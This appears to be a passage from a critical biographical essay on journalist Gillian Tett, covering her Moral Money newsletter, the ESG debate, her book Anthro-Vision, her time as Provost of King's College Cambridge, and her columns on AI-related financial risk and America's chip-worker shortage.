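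The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Corporate Trade-Offs* (2023), an interview with Tett, calls her a cofounder of the Moral Money newsletter, as do several biographies. None of them says who founded it with her. It was most likely Billy Nauman. Roush's *Nauman named producer for FT's Moral Money* (2019) reported that he was the newsletter's producer a month before the launch. Patrick Temple-West, formerly of Politico, joined as a reporter in June.

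Tett says they were lucky with the timing. That summer the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, dropped its statement that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. The climate campaigner Greta Thunberg was becoming famous, and Tett says chief executives were hearing about her from their own children. There was also a gap in the coverage, similar to the one Tett had described in her iceberg memo. Darrach (2019), in *The Financial Times follows the money on the climate crisis*, wrote that financial reporters had until recently been largely silent on climate change.

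In each of its first two years, Moral Money won the newsletter prize for large news organisations from SABEW, the American business journalists' association. SABEW's *2019 Best in Business Honorees* praised the newsletter for linking to competitors' articles, including the Wall Street Journal's, and for its writers' replies to readers' comments. SABEW's *2020 Best in Business Honorees* praised its conversational writing and clear graphics. By 2024 Tett was calling Moral Money the FT's most successful "mini brand", and Nikkei had started a Japanese version.

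### The argument over ESG

Tett bases her case for ESG more on the risks a company runs by ignoring society than on virtue. She contrasts the present with the years around 1970, when the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's responsibility was to its shareholders. Outsiders then knew little about a company beyond its reports to shareholders, and they expected governments to solve social problems. When Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* started a campaign against pesticides in the 1960s, Tett says, Carson appealed to government and the unions rather than to companies.

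Outsiders can now track a factory's emissions, trust in chief executives and governments has collapsed, and people expect companies to act. Governments of both the right and the left also interfere more in business, often on grounds of national security. A company that looks only at its profits can therefore miss threats to them.

Some critics thought ESG was nothing new. In an October 2023 column, Somerset Webb quoted the finance professor Alex Edmans, who calls it "both extremely important and nothing special". She argued that good companies had always looked after their relations with staff, customers and suppliers, and that fund managers had added box-ticking, "greenwashing and grandstanding". Tett remarked that opponents of ESG had no alternative to offer, but the ordinary good management Somerset Webb described is one.

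Stuart Kirk, then head of responsible investing at HSBC's asset management arm, raised a different objection in May 2022. Investment Week's *Who cares if Miami is six metres under water in 100 years?* (2022) reported his argument that climate change was not a financial risk investors needed to worry about. Tett's version of the case withstands this objection better than most, because the dangers she describes come from regulators, customers and campaigners, who can hurt a company long before rising seas do.

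Tett accepted many of the critics' points. She told the Brunswick Review that the idea of raising returns automatically by adding some ESG to a portfolio "was always ridiculous", and that supporters had been slow to admit that there were trade-offs and often sacrifices. She thought that environmental and social aims could conflict, and that it was in many ways a mistake to put them in one category. She also acknowledged that the data were still open to challenge. She had seen the same hype and confusing labels in derivatives, and regarded a backlash as normal.

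But she expected the substance to last. Companies accused of greenwashing, or claiming more than they did, had turned to "greenhushing", or doing the work without talking about it. She also expected European rules to produce what she called a "squeeze to the top". A multinational that must report its emissions under European rules finds it cheaper to use one system everywhere, so those rules bind American firms too. California's car-emission standards had affected German carmakers in the same way. This works only while the jurisdiction keeps its rules strict.

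The record since then is mixed. After Trump's re-election many American companies dropped their ESG reporting. Starbucks, Mastercard and Procter & Gamble were among those that weakened or ended policies tying executives' pay to ESG. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks committed to cutting their emissions to zero by 2050, collapsed after the big American banks left. In *ESG investing isn't dead*, Greenberg (2026) reported that investors withdrew $27 billion from ESG funds in late 2025 and a further $935 million in January 2026. The financial advisers he interviewed said that investing by one's values was maturing rather than disappearing, though advisers who sell such investments have an interest in believing this. In *ESG is out of fashion. The risks remain*, Williams (2026) reported that speakers at a Climate Week panel advised firms to worry about the risks and forget the label.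 Both views are close to Tett's position. Greenhushing makes her forecast hard to check, because a company that has stopped talking about its ESG work looks much like one that has abandoned it.

In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Tett's column that week, *Trump's climate tirade will not stop the new ESG*, argued that there was now a different ESG, standing for energy, security and growth. Europe wanted renewable power because it was cheaper and reduced dependence on Russia. Texas had become the biggest American centre for renewables because it needed the electricity, and technology companies wanted cheap energy for their data centres. China dominated the supply chains and had a strong incentive to keep the boom going.

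Tett cited a UN estimate that 90 per cent of newly installed renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels. She admitted that the advantage was smaller in windy northern countries such as Britain and Germany, which still need fossil fuels as a backup. She thought Trump could not easily stop the trend abroad, and doubted that he could win an energy contest with China in the long run.

The column makes a good case for renewable energy, but not for the older idea. The new acronym leaves out the treatment of workers and the way boards run companies, and the motive is openly self-interest. In 2019 she had seen companies widening their sense of purpose. Six years later she argued that governments and technology firms would buy solar panels for their own reasons. She could be right about the panels even if the wider change of purpose was shallow.

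### "Anthro-Vision"

For years, when Tett told people she had studied anthropology, they rolled their eyes and asked what the point was. *Anthro-Vision* (2021) is her answer. She described it to Macfarlane as a "hymn of practical praise to cultural anthropology". She reluctantly built it around her own life because she could not find a better story to hold it together.

The book presents anthropology as a journey in three parts. The first is making the strange familiar, which means learning how people very different from oneself think. The second is making the familiar strange, by looking back at home and noticing how odd its customs are. The third is using both views to listen for social silence.

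Finance is the recurring business example in Tett's account of her own career. After Tajikistan, she studied London's bankers in the same way, and compared them with medieval priests who spoke "financial Latin" to a congregation that could not follow it. Nobody objected, because consumers were getting cheap loans and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of America's central bank, had given his blessing.

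Tett saw the traders from the inside and became convinced that most of them believed what they said, so she did not look for villains. After her years in Japan, she could also treat their faith in market prices as a local belief. She had first turned to credit because it was a "social silence", a subject people rarely discussed.

Success stories like this one do not show that the method works better than others. A writer looking back remembers the silence that hid a crisis and forgets the many that hid nothing. Ann Pettifor and Warren Buffett also warned early about debt or derivatives, without first doing a year of fieldwork. A fair test would compare companies that hired anthropologists with similar ones that did not, or check predictions that anthropologists had written down in advance.

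Moral Money was a second test of Tett's method, with a less flattering outcome. The method worked well for finding news. She noticed a movement that her colleagues were ignoring and built a successful publication on it. The method was less reliable for predicting how long the movement would last. People who attend ESG conferences tend to believe in ESG, and listening to them carefully does not show whether everyone else will go along. In Nice, Tett had come to distrust a group's account of itself, whereas she began as a sceptic of ESG and was won over. She later criticised the movement's hype.

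Tett says she hates much of the book. She says that senior people who have read it, "or claimed to have read it", tell her they think differently about anthropology. She cares more about the students who say it gave them the confidence to use their training outside universities, and about the parents it has persuaded that the subject can lead to a career. These responses are good evidence that the book has improved anthropology's reputation, but it is much harder to know whether it has improved anyone's business decisions.

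### Honours

Tett received honours from both of her professions in these years. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gave her its President's Medal in 2011. SABEW gave her its prize for best feature article in 2012 for a piece about the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

Tett was Columnist of the Year in 2014, though sources disagree about who gave the award. *FT news editor Peter Spiegel appointed US managing editor* (Tobitt, 2019) credits the British Journalism Awards, while the FT's announcement, *FT appoints Gillian Tett US managing editor* (InPublishing), credits the Press Awards. The FT must be right, because its announcement dates from May 2014 and the British Journalism Awards take place at the end of the year. In 2017 the media company Editorial Intelligence named her Foreign Commentator of the Year.

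Universities including Lancaster, Exeter, Miami and St Andrews gave her honorary degrees between 2015 and 2019, and Goldsmiths in London made her an honorary fellow. According to a biography by Network 20/20, a New York foreign-policy organisation, she was the first recipient of the Royal Anthropological Institute's Marsh Award. By then she had been a full-time journalist for about twenty years.

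## King's College and the columns on finance and AI, since 2023

### The office of Provost

In February 2023 King's College, Cambridge, elected Tett as its 45th Provost (King's College *News*, 2023). She succeeded the mathematician Michael Proctor that October. Another anthropologist, Edmund Leach, known for his study of politics in highland Burma, had become Provost in 1966.

Tett has continued to work as a journalist. Her college page lists her as a member of the FT's editorial board, and she writes weekly columns, according to *Dr Gillian Tett*, a biography from the Bennett School, Cambridge's school of public policy. In the 2024 New Year Honours she received an OBE, a British state honour, for services to economic journalism. The student newspaper Varsity gave the reason as "financial journalism" in *Cambridge academics and residents given New Year honours*.

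She told Macfarlane that she took the job mainly because universities are among the few things in which Britain still leads the world. She thought the government and the public did far too little to support them.

A provost has much less power than a company's chief executive. The fellows, the college's senior academics, elect the provost, and their governing body makes the main decisions. The provost can represent the college, raise money and bring people together, but needs the fellows' agreement for almost any real change. Before Tett started, Macfarlane suggested a few small goals, including a new coffee machine for the fellows and a toilet for visitors. A year later she had achieved neither. The missing toilet outraged her. She had thought of buying the coffee machine herself, but could not tell whether most of the fellows wanted one.

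### The first year and after

In September 2024, looking back on her first year, Tett said she had not done very much. In her first few weeks she had acted on three risks to the college's reputation that she thought could cause a lot of damage. She did not tell Macfarlane what they were, so readers cannot judge from her account how serious they were or how well she handled them. She had also invited speakers and sent some students on international projects. The reaction to even these modest steps persuaded her that most people wanted her to be "symbolic".

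Tett complained that the way King's governed itself blocked obvious improvements and wasted clever people's time. Her example was a debate about a fence that took up 120 "man hours", the equivalent of forty people meeting for three hours. She thought the people involved should have been winning Nobel Prizes instead.

Macfarlane reminded her that functionalist anthropologists used to work out what seemingly pointless customs were for. Tett agreed that many such explanations were valid. She said she used her training every day and thought of the college as if it were a Tajik village or a Japanese community. But she was also its head, and had to ask whether customs that had worked well 150 years ago still did. She did not say what purpose the fence debate might have served. Arguing over small matters may keep fellows in the habit of sharing power over large ones, and a provost in a hurry would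 probably underrate that.

She had four aims for the following years. She wanted to publicise the fellows' research, partly to raise money, and planned to interview them on a podcast. She also wanted to create more debate inside the college through dinners and talks, and to connect students with the world of work. Finally, she wanted to professionalise the college's operations, which she called "the plumbing", and said that without this work the college would end up as "a sort of dining society". King's had not had a risk register, a list of what could go wrong and who is responsible for each risk.

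The clearest progress has been on students' careers. According to King's College, Cambridge's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a Futures Tutor began work in autumn 2024, coaching students, helping them apply for internships and finding them mentors among former students. Tett credited the plan to the senior tutor, Myfanwy Hill. The college also expanded its communications team and appointed a director of research. Tett credited much of the behind-the-scenes work to Ivan Collister, the First Bursar, who runs the college's finances. He expected spending on education and research to reach about £8 million in 2026, double its pre-pandemic level, and aimed for the college to break even.

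King's also reached its £100 million fundraising target in 2024-25, after a seven-year campaign. The campaign was about five years old when Tett arrived, so her predecessor deserves much of the credit. Her share of the other changes is also hard to isolate, because the college is run by committee and few decisions are made by one person.

By Tett's own account, some of her speakers' visits went well and others did not, and some people may have felt that she had brought "too much of the world" to King's. She did not name the speakers. The college's events in 2024-25 included a lecture by the American writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, followed by a dinner discussion with fellows and students. Rana Mitter, a historian of China, also gave a lecture on the day he became an honorary fellow. The Annual Report presents the Coates lecture as a highlight, but annual reports are unlikely to include complaints.

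In May 2024 pro-Palestinian protesters set up a camp outside King's. Macfarlane was pleased to see it and told Tett he was glad if she had supported it in some way. She replied about the war without mentioning the camp. She called the killing of Israelis on 7 October 2023 and the suffering in Gaza horrific, opposed both the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Hamas, and said only a two-state solution could work. Her answer left it unclear whether she had helped the protesters, tolerated them or had no say.

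In May 2025 the governing body of King's approved a Responsible Investment Policy, under which the college would stop investing in arms manufacturers and in companies involved in activities widely regarded as illegal, such as occupation. The decision was collective, and Tett's part in it is unclear. Students had helped to develop the policy through a working group. Their union's president, Beni Warner, called it a "major milestone" in the Annual Report and thanked the First Bursar and everyone else involved.

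### The AI boom and the debt behind it

The Business Times, a Singapore daily, reprints some of Tett's columns. Those it has carried since September 2025 range from the price of silver to chief executives' loyalty to Trump. Several are about artificial intelligence, which she treats mainly as a financial subject.

*Behind the AI bubble, another tech revolution could be brewing* (Tett, 2025) began with two pieces of news from the same week in November. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced quarterly revenue of $57 billion, up 62 per cent from a year earlier. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, confirmed he was leaving Meta to start his own company. LeCun thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were reaching their limits. He preferred "world models", which sort information in a way inspired by how humans learn.

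Most talk of an AI bubble was about the risk that companies would buy less AI than investors hoped, or buy it later. Tett thought this risk was real, but LeCun's departure drew her attention to another. Investors were assuming that large language models were the main way to build AI, and that only companies with enormous capital could exploit them. Either assumption could be wrong, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that cheaper models were possible, and IBM and others were working on different designs.

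If one of these approaches won, the equipment that technology companies were buying might lose much of its value, and so might the collateral behind their loans. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had called AI a "good bubble" because it would leave useful infrastructure behind. Tett answered that AI chips do not last as long as railway tracks or fibre-optic cables. This matters most to lenders. If a company buys chips that will be obsolete in five years with a ten-year loan repaid in equal instalments, after five years it will still owe half the money, secured by chips worth almost nothing.

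Tett made no prediction, writing "I don't know" and accepting that the big technology companies might adapt and keep their lead. A year later the boom had not collapsed, and large language models were still dominant and improving fast. This counts against LeCun's view that the models were near their limits, but much less against Tett's worry about debt. Even if nothing replaces these models, lenders could lose money if better chips make the old chips obsolete.

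In February 2026 she wrote about the effects abroad in "Reasons to worry about America's investment position with the rest of the world". A country's net international investment position is the value of what its residents own abroad minus the value of what foreigners own in that country. America's is negative by more than $20 trillion. The Business Times warned in its caption to the column that if the US technology bubble burst, "the pain will spread beyond America". Foreigners hold many American shares, so they would bear part of the loss. On paper, a crash might improve America's position, because those foreign holdings would be worth less.

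Tett had already told Macfarlane in September 2024 that America depended on lenders. The US government had to refinance about $9 trillion of debt over the next year, and she expected its debt auctions to grow by about 30 per cent within 12 to 18 months. She thought a big crisis could well happen within two or three years if Trump won that November's election. His team wanted a weaker dollar and less independence for the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and his plans looked inflationary. Even so, she did not expect the world to abandon the dollar in her lifetime, because about 80 per cent of cross-border trade is invoiced in dollars and neither the euro nor the Chinese currency was ready to replace it.

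Trump won, the dollar fell in 2025, and his administration put heavy pressure on the Federal Reserve. By early December 2026 this had not led to a debt crisis, though the period she named runs until September 2027. Another of her judgements failed within days of the election. She had heard that people like Mike Pompeo, Trump's former secretary of state, might make a second Trump administration as tough on Russia as Joe Biden's, but Trump announced that Pompeo would not be part of it.

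Her March 2026 column was headlined "Should investors worry about a 2008-style shock?" The worry was about private credit, or loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. These funds had lent heavily to software companies, and investors feared that AI would undermine the borrowers' business, for instance by letting customers write their own programs. Private-credit lending to software companies had passed $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

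The strongest parallel with 2008 is the risk that many loans will fail together, which ruined the mortgage CDOs. A fund that lends to fifty software companies looks diversified, but a single invention could hurt all fifty. The main difference is that banks in 2008 had funded long-term holdings with short-term borrowing, which their lenders could refuse to renew within days. Investors in private-credit funds usually cannot withdraw their money so quickly, so heavy losses are less likely to start a panic, though banks also lend to the funds.

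The Chicago article argues that investors should worry less about software and more about the loans that pay for chips and data centres. Many private-credit funds disclose their loans to software companies, but much of the lending for AI infrastructure is far harder to observe. Tett's idea of social silence also draws attention to debts that few people can see or discuss. By May she was citing a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that lending for data centres was likely to lead to defaults. No shock on the scale of 2008 had occurred by early December.

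### AI in banks and in the job market

Tett (2026) opens that May column, *Humans still matter more than AI in finance*, with a New York financier whose summer interns in 2025 were the first he had met who had grown up with AI. They seemed brilliant until senior colleagues questioned them and found their ideas shallow. His firm offered jobs to fewer interns than usual and began to look for more humanities students.

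Tett admitted that this was "one tiny anecdote" and then turned to surveys. In one by Nvidia, which sells AI chips, 89 per cent of finance executives said AI was raising their revenues. Cambridge's Judge Business School got less positive results when it surveyed 628 finance companies, AI companies and regulators. (Tett disclosed that she works at the university.) It found that 81 per cent of private finance groups used AI, mostly for back-office work. Only 40 per cent of respondents reported any rise in profits, 43 per cent saw no change, and more than half struggled to measure AI's value to them.

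Tett noted that only a quarter of the respondents expected job losses across the industry, while 58 per cent expected AI to lead to more hiring or retraining in their own organisations. This is weak evidence that jobs are safe, because the figures reflect employers' expectations and the 58 per cent includes retraining existing staff, which creates no new jobs.

The column lists several ways in which AI could damage the financial system:

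- Attackers could use it to break into banks' computers and cause a crisis. This was the most immediate fear, and the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had met leading financiers to discuss the threat from Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic.
- Many firms' systems could make the same trades at the same time, which would turn a modest fall in prices into a steep one.
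- Banks rely on a few cloud-computing companies that financial regulators do not oversee.
- Models hallucinate, which means that they produce false statements that look like facts.

Tett also worried about regulators, who were adopting AI at half the rate of the companies they supervised. As one response, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was offering small finance companies free data and computing power to test their ideas in a controlled setting.

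These are all risks to finance. Tett does not discuss in the column whether people can keep control of much more capable systems, or whether AI could help somebody build a biological weapon. She wrote that "intelligent machines do not automatically deploy themselves either for good or bad", and that human strategy is crucial. That is a reasonable reply to people who expect AI to raise profits by itself. It is less reassuring about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and which half of the private finance groups in the Judge survey were already adopting. In the Macfarlane interview she briefly mentioned international rules, saying that America and China were, surprisingly, working together on AI frameworks.

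Tett's answer to AI is largely education. *Anthro-Vision* had called for a second kind of "AI", anthropology intelligence, alongside artificial intelligence. Her foreword to the King's College, Cambridge report described critical thinking as "crucial in an age engulfed by AI" and also appealed for donations. As head of the college, she has an obvious interest in this argument. It has some support from a financier who recruits more humanities students, but only a comparison of their later work with that of science graduates would show whether he was right.

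### Why Trump's chip factories are short of engineers

In *Why Trump's tech dreams are quietly crumbling* (FT, 30 October 2026), Tett looked at Trump's promise to bring chip-making back to America from Taiwan and elsewhere. She began with Philip Wong, a Stanford professor and former chief scientist at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Wong had found that only 17 per cent of his former doctoral students worked at companies that make chips, such as Intel or TSMC. Most of the others worked at companies that design or use chips, such as Nvidia and Google, or had left the industry for firms like McKinsey. He told her that these employers offered better pay, careers and working conditions. In South Korea, by contrast, chipmakers are among the most popular employers.

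The government was subsidising chipmakers under a 2022 law that Trump had once condemned, and it owned 10 per cent of Intel. TSMC and other companies had promised more than $250 billion of new investment in factories. But Tett argued that industrial policy works only if it is consistent, comprehensive and long-term, and that Trump's was none of these. An American technology trade association estimated that his tariffs would add $450 billion to the cost of chip factories and the rest of the AI supply chain between 2026 and 2030. The association was lobbying against the tariffs, so its figure may be high.

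She also heard complaints about electricity and permits, but emphasised the shortage of workers most. A report by McKinsey and industry groups estimated the shortfall at up to 157,000. According to the headline of *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (Morales, 2026), only 3 per cent of American engineering graduates go into chipmaking. This national figure makes Wong's more convincing, since one Stanford professor's students are a small and unusual group.

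Tett considered four remedies. America could copy Asia's long-term industrial policies, but these clash with its free-market beliefs and its federal system. In Arizona, where community colleges were training engineers, she heard that it was extremely hard to get rival chip companies to cooperate. America could bring in foreign engineers, which was already happening quietly, or encourage foreign graduates of its universities to stay. Trump's supporters hated both ideas, and his government had restricted visas and expelled some South Korean workers.

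The fourth remedy was to accept that no country can make everything itself. America is strong at inventing, designing, financing and using chips, while Asian countries are better at manufacturing them. Tett wanted the White House to support skilled immigration, trade and cooperation with allies, but saw it attacking its trading partners instead. She makes a strong case on cost but says little about security. A government that fears losing access to Taiwan's factories in a war may decide to pay much more for chips made at home, even if they never become competitive.

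"Crumbling" is also a strong word for what the column describes. TSMC and Micron had delayed some of their plans because they lacked workers and supplies, but had not withdrawn the billions they had promised. A week later ABC News' *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training* (2026) reported that colleges in Arizona were offering a free three-month course that led to job interviews with big technology companies. Such courses can train technicians quickly, but engineers still need years of training.
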